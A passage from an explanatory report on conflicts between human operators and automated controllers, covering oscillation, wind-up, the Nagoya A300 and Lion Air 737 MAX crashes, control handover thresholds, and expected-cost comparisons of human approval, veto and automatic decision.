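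The National Research Council had described this danger two years earlier. It found that accidents had occurred when pilots suddenly had to take manual control. Often this was because the autopilot disengaged while the aircraft was, unknown to the pilot, badly out of trim (out of balance in pitch or roll). Flight 3838 fits only partly, because the captain caused the disconnection himself and the stabiliser had moved by less than half a degree, with the mismatch mainly in the column.

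An Athens court convicted the captain of manslaughter in 2002. The appeal judges gave him a shorter, suspended sentence and faulted him for not switching on the seat-belt sign. The investigators listed both the unfastened belts and the poor assessment of the repeated warnings as causes. Blaming the pilot alone would also conflict with the National Research Council's view that in most severe cases attributed to pilot error, the aircraft's behaviour misleads the pilot into making things worse. A safe sequence of actions is often easy to find afterwards, but not while the aircraft is swinging.

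### How to prevent them

The most direct remedies reduce delay. The National Research Council recommends dividing the total allowable delay among the subsystems and holding each to its share, because sensors, computers and actuators that each seem fast enough can together make an aircraft slow to respond. It also recommends software that never commands a control surface to move faster than it can.

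Wind-up, the build-up of a controller's effort while something else keeps it from reaching its target, needs a separate remedy. If software keeps adding to its nose-up command after the elevator has reached its stop, it must work off the excess before the elevator can respond to the pilot reversing the column. The remedy is to cap the command at what the elevator can deliver. Boeing made a change of this kind after a 777 test aircraft began pitching up and down on landing in July 1994, when its automatic speedbrakes pushed the nose down and the pilot overcorrected. The engineers removed a delay that appeared when the pilot reversed a large column movement, and smoothed the speedbrakes' effect.

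The National Research Council recommends few control modes and smooth transitions between them, to avoid sudden changes in gain. On both the YF-22 and Flight 3838, the pilot's correction might have worked if the aircraft had responded as he expected.

The National Research Council advises engineers to assume that a new aircraft is susceptible to oscillation until they have shown otherwise, and to have pilots attempt precise, urgent tasks that make them correct hard. The Swedish manufacturer Saab developed a test in which the pilot repeatedly slams the stick from one stop to the other. The Council rejects the argument that "a pilot would never do that". On the 777, customers' pilots found several problems that Boeing's pilots had missed, perhaps because test pilots unconsciously adapt to an aircraft's faults.

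None of this guaranteed a safe aircraft in 1997. Engineers had useful criteria for oscillations caused by ordinary delay, but no validated ones for those involving rate limits or mode changes. Simulators couldn't reproduce the YF-22 crash even after investigators knew what had happened. Nobody knew how often oscillations occurred in service. Almost every fly-by-wire aircraft had shown them during development. Airlines and air forces reported almost none, but aircraft in service recorded much less data and their pilots had little training in recognising an oscillation. A quarter of a century later, *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) was still addressing how to analyse, mitigate and detect them.

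### Drones at the end of a slow link

The mechanism applies most directly to a person who steers a drone by hand through a video link. If the link adds one second to the earlier delay of 0.25 seconds, the operator has to reduce ω from 3 to 0.6 to keep the same phase margin. With corrections five times gentler, a drone in gusty air may drift too far before the operator brings it back. These figures come from applying the crossover model to an invented link, not from measurements of a military drone.

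Designers can avoid the problem by letting the drone stabilise itself and having the operator set only a route or a height, so that the fast corrections no longer pass through the link. But the operator can still give orders based on an old picture or, as Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn, intervene after the machine has finished an action. Suppose a drone that is too far north corrects its own position, but the operator still sees it in the old position and orders it 200 metres south. This creates a new error, and if the next picture is equally old, the operator may repeat the order.

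The interface designed by Cleland-Huang and colleagues tracks what each drone is doing and disables buttons for actions that no longer make sense. It could block an order for a drone that has already gone home, but it would still allow a repeated order to move 200 metres south. Sending a position ("hold over the bridge") would be safer than sending a correction, because repeating it does no harm. The researchers offer design examples and don't measure whether their interface prevents repeated corrections.

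### Command decisions, where the evidence is only analogy

The same arithmetic can describe a headquarters. Suppose reporting a fuel shortage to the staff and delivering the extra fuel takes six hours in total. If the staff send more than about 26% of the reported shortfall every hour, the crossover model predicts growing swings between shortage and glut, with each full cycle lasting about a day. Stability depends on the product of gain and delay, so an organisation that reacts over hours can be as unstable as a pilot who reacts in fractions of a second.

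But this is only an analogy, because the crossover model describes a trained person tracking a continuous signal, and the recorded oscillations come from aircraft. A staff officer can telephone the depot, remember the convoy already on the road or wait for the next report. An enemy may also be causing the shortage and may change tactics in response to the convoys. The model gives a staff good reason to keep a list of orders that have not yet taken effect, but it can't predict whether there would be swings or how large they would be.

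An experiment funded by the US Office of Naval Research comes closer to military command but tests something different. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 video-game players each command a carrier group in six naval games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Players had 30 seconds to decide while the game went on, and saw a final score at the end.

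Players who sent defenders late and a few at a time scored best. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even when they left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision because the result came only after a series of linked decisions. Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included narrower wins and losses (p = 0.135).

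The experiment can't show that delay caused these mistakes, because no group received immediate feedback. Players could also watch a running score, so their feedback was only partly delayed. The difficulty changed between games, so some players may have been adapting to a new opponent instead of reacting to their last result. The 26 players provided only 130 pairs of consecutive games to compare.

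Parakh and Feigh did not measure oscillation either. The planner with the patrol boat knew which way to steer but overcorrected in response to old information, whereas many of the players seem to have corrected the wrong thing. Smaller corrections would not have helped them. They needed to know which decision had lost them the game. Parakh and Feigh suggest that an interface could show how much each decision contributed to the result, but they have not yet tested one.

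## When human and algorithm pursue different targets

The planner and the software steering the patrol boat had the same target line, and they failed because their readings were old. A person and an algorithm can also counteract each other with up-to-date readings if their targets differ. For example, a pilot may push an aircraft's nose down to land while the autopilot raises it to climb away.

### Two controllers and one output

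Suppose the person and the machine each have a control that raises or lowers the nose. The nose angle, y, is the sum of the person's effort, h, and the machine's effort, m. The person's target is an angle of 10, and the machine's target is 0. Each keeps adding effort as long as its own error lasts, at a rate of 0.1 per second for each unit of error:

dh/dt = 0.1 × (10 − y)

dm/dt = 0.1 × (0 − y)

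Adding the two equations gives dy/dt = 0.1 × (10 − 2y), so the angle settles at 5. That is below the person's target and above the machine's, so the person keeps adding 0.5 units of effort a second and the machine keeps subtracting 0.5. These changes cancel, so the angle stays at 5 while the difference between the two efforts keeps growing. In the table, both efforts start at zero and the machine's can't go below −30.

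| Time | Person's effort | Machine's effort | Nose angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 7.2 | −2.8 | 4.3 |
| 30 s | 17.5 | −12.5 | 5.0 |
| 60 s | 32.5 | −27.5 | 5.0 |
| 65 s | 35.0 | −30.0 (limit) | 5.0 |
| 75 s | 38.2 | −30.0 | 8.2 |
| 95 s | 39.8 | −30.0 | 9.8 |

For most of the first minute, anyone watching only the angle would see a steady aircraft, but the person and the machine are both winding up, each adding input that cancels the other's. At 65 seconds the machine reaches its limit and can no longer cancel the person's additions, so the angle moves to the person's target. If the person had reached a limit first, the angle would have moved to 0.

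Ending the contest early can also be dangerous. If the person lets go at 60 seconds and their effort drops to zero, the angle falls from 5 to −27.5. If someone switches the machine off instead, its effort may stay at its last value, as when a motor stops and leaves a control surface in place. The person then needs an effort of 37.5 to reach the target, and a person whose maximum is 33 can't raise the nose above 5.5.

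Correcting harder makes the conflict grow faster. If the person corrects three times as fast, the angle settles at 7.5 instead of 5, but each side's effort changes by 0.75 a second instead of 0.5. Capping each command at what its control can deliver fixes wind-up in a single controller, but it doesn't help much here because both sides can still push to their caps.

Monitoring the efforts themselves is more useful. An alarm that sounded when the two efforts were in opposite directions and each exceeded 5 units would go off after about 15 seconds, 50 seconds before the machine reached its limit.

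### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. The timeline in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) shows that the crew and the autopilot increasingly opposed each other through two control surfaces at the tail. The crew moved the elevators, and the autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser to which the elevators are hinged.

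The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At 20:14:05 local time, about 1,070 feet up, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and gripping the knob moves the fingers in the direction that triggers it. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to disengage go-around mode, but it stayed on.

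At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish which pilot, but thought he probably wanted help returning to the descent path. Because go-around mode was still on, the autopilots commanded a climb, while the first officer, on the captain's orders, kept pushing the nose down.

The A300 allowed the first officer and the autopilot to control pitch at the same time. A strong enough push on the control column disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but left it controlling the stabiliser. The more the first officer pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser to restore the climb.

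| Local time | Elevators, nose-down | Stabiliser, nose-up | Nose above horizontal | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:18 | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° | 145 knots |
| 20:14:25 | 5.6° | 6.7° | 4.6° | 146 knots |
| 20:14:31 | 6.0° | 9.5° | 1.8° | 141 knots |
| 20:14:37 | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° | 138 knots |
| 20:14:49 | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° | 129 knots |
| 20:14:57 | 9.9° | 12.3° | 8.6° | 127 knots |
| 20:15:03 | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° | 128 knots |
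| 20:15:11 | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° | 135 knots |

For the first half-minute the nose was only between one and six degrees up, and the aircraft began to descend, partly because the first officer had reduced thrust. Meanwhile the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit. The first officer seems to have tried three times to relieve the heavy force on the control column with his trim switch, which normally moves the stabiliser, but the switch did nothing while an autopilot was engaged.

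At 20:14:49 he disconnected the autopilots. The stabiliser stayed at 12.3 degrees, and he told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. Eight seconds later automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose of the badly out-of-trim aircraft up further. The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the column fully forward. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and added thrust to climb away. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground at about 20:15:45, less than a minute and a half after the crew engaged the autopilots.

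The simple model explains the calm first half-minute but not the outcome. It predicts that the person would prevail once the stabiliser reached its limit, since the elevators still had about six degrees of travel left. But the model assumes the two efforts are equally strong, when a degree of stabiliser has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator. The extra thrust then worked against the crew as well.

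### What the crew could have noticed

Airbus originally gave the A300-600 a sound that warned pilots whenever the stabiliser kept moving. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it entirely whenever the autopilot was on. The remaining signs of movement were a position indicator and two turning wheels on the central console, outside the pilots' normal view and in a dark cockpit. The crew had no warning that they and the autopilot were moving the controls in opposite directions.

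The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on. He may also have thought that pilots could safely overpower them, as they could in some other phases of an approach. The manual was confusing on this point because it described overpowering the autopilot as a protection against malfunctions but also warned against doing it in go-around mode. To turn that mode off, the crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode; pressing the button for landing mode was not enough.

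In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of Airbus aircraft had worked against the automatic system until the stabiliser was badly out of trim. After the first, Airbus developed a change that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column, but this did not work in go-around mode. In June 1993 Airbus offered a version that covered go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to make it only when the flight computers needed repair. None was sent for repair before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the change would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft from going badly out of trim.

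Below 400 feet, however, a pilot could still have caused the same problem. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, recommended reviewing the design so that pilot input above a set force would disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. It also recommended that the aircraft alert the crew whenever the stabiliser moved, regardless of who or what had commanded it.

### Lion Air Flight 610

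Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Java on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Software kept making the same correction, and for several minutes the captain kept undoing it, whereas on the Airbus the autopilot's inputs had built up in one direction. The main source for the Lion Air sequence is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee.

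The software was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. It worked in a fixed sequence:

- It could act only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off.
- If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, it moved the stabiliser nose-down. It used one sensor, on the left or right side, depending on which flight computer was in charge.
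- A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control column.
- If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot had finished trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

The five-second rule was based on the assumption that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time. A pilot's reversal did not count as evidence that MCAS might be wrong. On this flight the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, so the condition that triggered MCAS kept recurring.

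MCAS first acted at 06:22:33 local time, when the flaps had fully retracted, and moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, and extending them removed one of the conditions for MCAS to activate. The crew retracted them two and a half minutes later, apparently without discussing it, and the sustained cycle began at 06:25:27.

KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots from then until the recording ended. The automatic commands started about every 15 seconds on average. Many came exactly five seconds after a pilot released the switch, so their timing depended on the reset rule and the length of the pilots' corrections, not on delayed information.

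The captain held this cycle roughly in balance for more than five minutes. While he was flying, the times in the report add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down movement and about 123 seconds of nose-up trim. He needed the extra time because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches did. The recorded positions suggest about 0.25 units a second for MCAS and 0.2 for the switches. At those rates, each second of automatic trim took about 1.25 seconds to undo, so the two totals almost cancel.

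The net change in each cycle is therefore:

nose-down change = 0.25 × a − 0.2 × p

Here a is the number of seconds MCAS trims, and p is the number of seconds the pilot trims back. If MCAS trims for eight seconds, the pilot has to trim back for ten to offset it. If the pilot trims back for only one second, each cycle leaves the trim 1.8 units further nose-down. Starting from 5.4, the trim reaches zero, the end of the scale, after three cycles.

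### The last minute

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had spent much of the flight reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. No one in the published excerpts from the cockpit recording explains how much nose-up trim the captain had been adding.

| Automatic trim starts | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Last recorded stabiliser position | First officer's pull on the column |
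|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

In these four cycles, the automatic trim ran for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed back for 10. MCAS started again at 06:31:53, and the recording ended a second later. The 93-pound pull is about 42 kilograms of force.

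Flight 140 is an example of wind-up, because the autopilot's inputs accumulated against the crew's until the stabiliser was near its limit. Flight 610 went through a repeating cycle in which MCAS did not accumulate error and the captain could return the stabiliser to roughly the same position each time. The stabiliser moved progressively in one direction only when the crew's corrections got shorter. By then the first officer was also using the elevators to pull against the stabiliser, as the crew of Flight 140 had used them to push against it.

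Another crew had stopped the same cycle in the same aircraft the evening before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The sensor had the same fault, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and the crew then trimmed by turning a wheel by hand. When the captain switched the motor back on, the aircraft pitched down again, so he switched the motor off and left it off. The flight landed safely after about an hour and a half.

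That captain's written report mentioned the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. It left out the runaway stabiliser and the use of the cut-out switches to stop it. The switches were back in their normal position after landing, and nobody had told the next crew about this remedy.

The aircraft also lacked an alert that could have pointed to the sensor. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to warn pilots if the two angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but a software error linked the alert to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing maintained the alert was unnecessary for safety. The alert could have given the crew a reason to connect the false readings on the captain's side with the stabiliser's movement. It might not have changed the outcome, because it would have given them no information about MCAS or how to respond.

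### Feeling the other's effort through a steering wheel

When a driver and lane-keeping software turn the same wheel toward different targets, the driver can feel the conflict. How it feels depends on whether the software's steering force builds up over time.

Suppose a driver moves one metre to the right to pass a row of cyclists, and the software pulls back towards the centre of the lane. One program pulls with 10 newtons for every metre the car is off-centre, so the driver feels a steady 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and the pull fades as the car returns. Another adds 2 newtons for every second the car stays one metre off, so after ten seconds the driver is resisting 20 newtons. If the driver then lets go, the car returns to the centre and runs past it, because the accumulated force starts to fall only once the car is on the other side.

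Designers still have a reason to let the software accumulate effort. Without this, the car would stay slightly off-centre on a road that slopes to one side. Capping the software's total force at a level the driver can easily overcome would keep most of this benefit. Designers could also have the software stop accumulating effort whenever the driver pushes the other way.

Force alone is an unreliable warning, though. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer at Nagoya must have felt the unusual resistance in the control column, but under stress he was slow to report it. The captain, who was giving the orders, could not feel it until he took over. In a drone control room, where a commander may direct an operator several seats away, a visible sign of opposing commands would alert both.

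### When control keeps changing hands

Control can also switch back and forth when the human and the machine share a target but the rule for transferring control is badly set. Suppose software estimates an operator's workload on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes over part of the task when the estimate exceeds 0.7. The workload reaches 0.75, the software steps in, and the workload falls to 0.55. If 0.7 is the only threshold, the software then hands the work back, and the workload returns to 0.75.

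The transfer lowers the estimate that triggered it, so the task would change hands again even though nothing about it had changed. If the software made a new estimate every five seconds, as the workload algorithm did in DARPA's exercise with a hundred robots, the task would change hands 12 times a minute.

The remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to hand work to the software and a lower one to hand it back. With a return threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the work when the operator's assisted workload is 0.55 and returns it only when falling demand brings that workload below 0.5. The operator's workload then rises by the 0.2 that the help had removed, to just under 0.7, and the operator can keep the task.

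In general, the two thresholds need to be further apart than the drop in workload that the transfer causes:

return threshold < takeover threshold − relief from the transfer

With these numbers, the limit is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so a return threshold of 0.5 only just works. But real workload estimates are noisy. If each can be off by up to 0.05, the software might estimate 0.49 when the true figure is 0.54. After the handover, the operator's true workload would be 0.74, and the next estimate could be as high as 0.79. The return threshold would have to be 0.4 or lower to rule out an immediate reversal.

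Taking the task back can also add work for a while, because the operator has to catch up with what the software has done. If this adds 0.1 for the first half-minute, the return threshold must fall by another 0.1, to 0.3. The software could instead ignore the first half-minute of readings, but it would then miss a real overload that began in that time.

A wide gap between the thresholds can leave the task with the software longer than necessary. With a return threshold of 0.3, the operator wouldn't get the task back until the workload without help had fallen below 0.5, a level at which the software would never have taken it. Meanwhile, the operator may lose track of the task. A minimum holding time, such as one minute, is simpler and limits how often control can switch. But if demand stays at 0.75, the task will still move between the operator and the software every minute.

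The two airliners show that the rule for returning control matters as much as the rule for taking it. On the unmodified A300, a pilot who pushed hard on the column took control of the elevators from the autopilot, which regained control when the pilot released the column. With the modification, a hard push would disconnect the autopilot until someone re-engaged it.

The 737 MAX used both kinds of rule for the same switch. Pressing the trim switch while the autopilot was flying disengaged the autopilot, and it stayed off. If MCAS was acting, the same switch only paused it, and it could start again after five seconds. That delay is not evidence of whether the pilot or the software was right.

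On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. A pilot's most natural response to an unwanted nose-down movement therefore had no effect on the stabiliser.

### Rejected proposals that come back

The same reset rule could cause trouble in a system that only makes recommendations. Suppose a faulty sensor leads air-defence software to identify an airliner as hostile and prompt an officer for permission to fire. The officer refuses, the sensor reading stays the same, and the software repeats the prompt 15 seconds later.

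If each refusal takes five seconds, this single track uses up a third of the officer's time. The repeated requests also make a mistake more likely. If an officer wrongly approves 1% of such requests and the mistakes are independent, the probability of approving at least one of 26 is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%. An officer who remembers the track may do better, while one who is tired of the alarm or has just taken over the watch may do worse.

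The danger is greater under a human veto, because the software's action goes ahead if the officer fails even once to answer in time. The officer has to be right on every cycle, as the captain of Flight 610 had to be.

One solution is for a refusal to last until the evidence changes. The software could raise the airliner again if it turned towards the ship or a second sensor confirmed the classification, but not because 15 seconds had passed. The request should also show the next watch that an officer has already refused it and why. If the officer was wrong the first time, this rule could delay the correction, because a missile that flies straight and steady may produce no new evidence until little of the response window is left. A fast-closing track may therefore justify one reminder before the deadline.

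## Choosing who decides by expected cost

Approval, veto and full delegation each fail differently, and a planner has to weigh how often each failure occurs and how much harm it does. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple method for deciding whether a human or an automated system should detect failures, a closely related choice. The method compares the two by expected value, the average result over many cases.

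The method needs the rates at which the human and the machine each miss real events and raise false alarms. It also needs the probability that there is something to detect, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Only the error rates depend on who decides. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per radar track is:

expected cost = p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × a × (cost of a wrong engagement)

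The base rate, p, is the share of tracks that are hostile. The miss rate, m, is the share of hostile tracks that get through, and a is the share of harmless tracks that the battery fires on. If one member of the team has both the lower m and the lower a, that member is the better decider at any base rate and any costs. Otherwise, which member is better depends on the base rate and the costs.

### A raid and a quiet watch

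Suppose a miss and a wrong engagement each cost 100. The machine detects 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly engages 5% of the others. An officer who answers in time detects 97% and wrongly engages 1%, but the probability of answering in time, f, depends on workload. The battery fires only with the officer's approval, so a late answer means a miss if the track is hostile but does no harm if it is an airliner. The officer's miss rate is therefore 1 − 0.97f, and the wrong-engagement rate is 0.01f.

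In a raid, half the tracks are hostile. The machine costs 5 per track, and the officer costs:

50 × (1 − 0.97f) + 50 × 0.01f = 50 − 48f

The expected cost is 2 if the officer always answers in time, but the officer is the better choice only if f exceeds about 0.94. At f = 0.9, the expected cost of approval is 6.8, even though the officer judges both kinds of track better than the machine does.

On a quiet watch, 2% of tracks are hostile. The machine's expected cost is still 5, because it errs equally often on hostile and harmless tracks. The expected cost of approval is now 2 − 0.96f, which is below 5 even if the officer never answers (f = 0), because the battery then never fires and misses only the two hostile tracks in every hundred. Out of 1,000 tracks, the machine would fire on 19 of the 20 hostile ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 72% of its targets would be harmless.

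Signal detection theory, which resembles Sheridan and Parasuraman's method, explains the reversal. It uses the ratio of how often a classifier calls a hostile track hostile to how often it calls a harmless one hostile. This ratio is 97 for the officer (97% against 1%) and 19 for the machine (95% against 5%). If firing on a harmless track costs the same as not firing on a hostile one, firing on a hostile classification lowers the expected cost only if the ratio exceeds the number of harmless tracks per hostile track. There is one harmless track per hostile track in the raid and 49 on the quiet watch, so the machine's classification justifies firing in the raid but not on the quiet watch.

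### Adding the veto

Under a human veto, the machine's decision takes effect if the officer does not respond. Assume for now that an officer who answers in time decides whether to fire, and can order a shot the machine did not propose. At f = 0.9, the veto has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 in the raid, compared with 6.8 for approval. On the quiet watch, the veto's expected cost is 0.9 × 1.04 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.44, compared with 1.14 for approval.

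Approval and veto give the same result whenever the officer answers, so the choice between them matters only when the officer doesn't. In that case, approval costs 100 for each hostile track and the veto costs 5 for every track, hostile or not, so the veto is better if more than 5% of tracks are hostile. The officer's skill and punctuality don't change this threshold, although the choice matters less if the officer is more punctual. At f = 0.99, the raid costs 2.5 under approval and 2.0 under the veto.

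The base rate and the default action can matter as much as skill. If training made the officer's judgement perfect but left f at 0.9, the expected cost of approval in the raid would fall from 6.8 to 5. Changing the default from hold to fire, without improving the officer's judgement, would lower it to 2.3.

These figures use the same f in both settings, but officers fall behind during a raid. In the steady stream from the earlier queueing example, the officer decided only 42% of tracks in time. At f = 0.42, the expected cost per track in the raid would be 29.8 under approval and 3.7 under the veto. The gap might be smaller in practice, because the tracks that take an officer longest are probably ambiguous, and the machine may err on more than 5% of those.

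*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared similar arrangements for responding to a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear power plant. The automation either needed the operator's approval, acted unless the operator vetoed it, or acted first and then informed the operator. The veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, while acting first gave the lowest mental workload. The best arrangement therefore depended on whether the planner wanted to reduce time or workload.

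### Changing the two costs

A missile that hits an aircraft carrier does far more harm than an interceptor that destroys a stray drone, but shooting down a full airliner may be worse than losing a patrol boat. The table keeps f at 0.9 and shows what happens when either a missed attack or a mistaken shootdown is ten times as harmful as the other.

| Share hostile | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong engagement | Machine alone | Approval | Veto | Never fire |
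|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 50 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 27.5 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 500 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 100 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 50 |
| 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 49.1 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 2 |

If a miss is ten times as harmful, the share of hostile tracks above which a veto is better than approval falls from 5% to about 0.5%, so the veto becomes the better choice on the quiet watch too. If a wrong engagement is ten times as harmful, that threshold rises to about 34%, but the veto is still the better choice in the raid.

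In the last row, never firing has the lowest expected cost. Firing would now require a ratio of 490, and the officer's is only 97. An officer who would fire on one harmless aircraft in a hundred is too quick to fire in a sky full of airliners and should demand more evidence first, but this doesn't mean the crew should switch the battery off. Demanding more evidence would lower the wrong-engagement rate and raise the miss rate. Designers can shift the software's threshold in the same way. A fair comparison would therefore first set the officer and the software each to the threshold that suits the base rate and the costs.

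### When the officer stops checking

Automation bias weakens the veto. Suppose that in a share b of the cases where the officer answers in time, the officer simply accepts the machine's classification. Those cases then cost as much as the machine alone:

- In the raid, the veto costs 2.3 + 2.7b.
- On the quiet watch, it costs 1.44 + 3.56b.

If the officer accepts half the classifications unchecked, the veto has an expected cost of about 3.7 in the raid and 3.2 on the quiet watch. On the quiet watch, the veto has a higher expected cost than never firing if the officer accepts more than about one classification in six unchecked (b above about 0.16).

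The same bias would add the same amount to approval's expected cost, so it changes the ranking only if people check less under one arrangement than under the other. They might check less under a veto, because the launch goes ahead if they do nothing. On the quiet watch, that would widen approval's lead. In the raid, the veto would still have the lower expected cost with these numbers. A veto that the officer never uses has an expected cost of 5, the same as the machine alone, while approval by an officer who checks every track has an expected cost of 6.8.

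### Take-offs, where the better decider changes within seconds

So far f has been a single number for a whole watch. Inagaki studied a decision in which the time left shrinks from second to second. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot has to abort the take-off or continue. The standard rule uses a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot aborts if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise takes off and makes an emergency landing.

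The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false, and a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

Serious accidents of this kind are rare. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reports figures from a US government training aid that covered about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, or about one in 3,000. Of the aborted take-offs, 97 ended in fatal accidents or serious damage to the aircraft, and only 21% of those 97 involved engine failure.

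Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an engine-failure alert, allowing for a false alert, a pilot who misreads the situation or can't decide whether the alert is true, and losses that vary with the situation. Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

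An invented example shows why authority should shift between the pilot and the computer. Suppose 90% of alerts are genuine, and the computer aborts the takeoff at every alert below V1. The pilot recognises every false alert and continues the takeoff, but hesitates in 10% of real failures and starts to brake a second or two late.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless abort | 1 | 5 |
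| Cost of a late abort | 0 | 100 |
| Computer's expected cost per alert | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Pilot's expected cost per alert | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 |

The pilot is equally skilled in both columns and recognises false alerts better than the computer does. Far below V1, that skill makes the pilot the better choice, because the aircraft has plenty of runway left and hesitation does no harm. Just below V1, the pilot does better than the computer only if they hesitate over fewer than about one in 180 real failures.

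Inagaki also looked for a way to leave authority with the pilot throughout. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. He proposed a display that says "Go" or "Abort" instead. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that this worked better than the conventional caution. But "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong a second later, which they argue could affect pilots' trust in the automation and in themselves. They proposed a display that shows pilots the message is valid only briefly.

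In Inagaki's account of the experiments, people with the improved display still decided less accurately than a team in which authority could pass to the computer. This counts against human-centred automation, a popular design principle which holds that a person must always have final authority. Inagaki accepts one practical reason for the principle, that computers fail and watching for those failures adds to the operator's work. But he argues that designers should use models, simulations and experiments to decide who should have final authority, instead of applying the principle everywhere. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) makes a similar case for letting a car take authority from its driver in some situations.

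Operators may not accept such a transfer. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) found that people's trust fell when they disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. When it acted without letting them intervene, their trust held up if it was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly reliable and occasionally wrong. Real equipment is occasionally wrong. An air-defence crew that distrusts its software might switch it off, and the expected-cost calculation would then no longer apply because it assumes the software is in use.

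The take-off proof also depends on the model's assumptions about costs and hesitation, and it covers only a computer that responds to engine failure. Nearly four in five of the serious cases in the training aid involved no engine failure, so a computer with authority over only that fault would leave most serious cases to the pilot.

### Why confidence can't choose the decider

A planner might combine both members' judgements on every track, for example by following the more confident member, instead of giving one member authority over a whole class of tracks. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe without further information.

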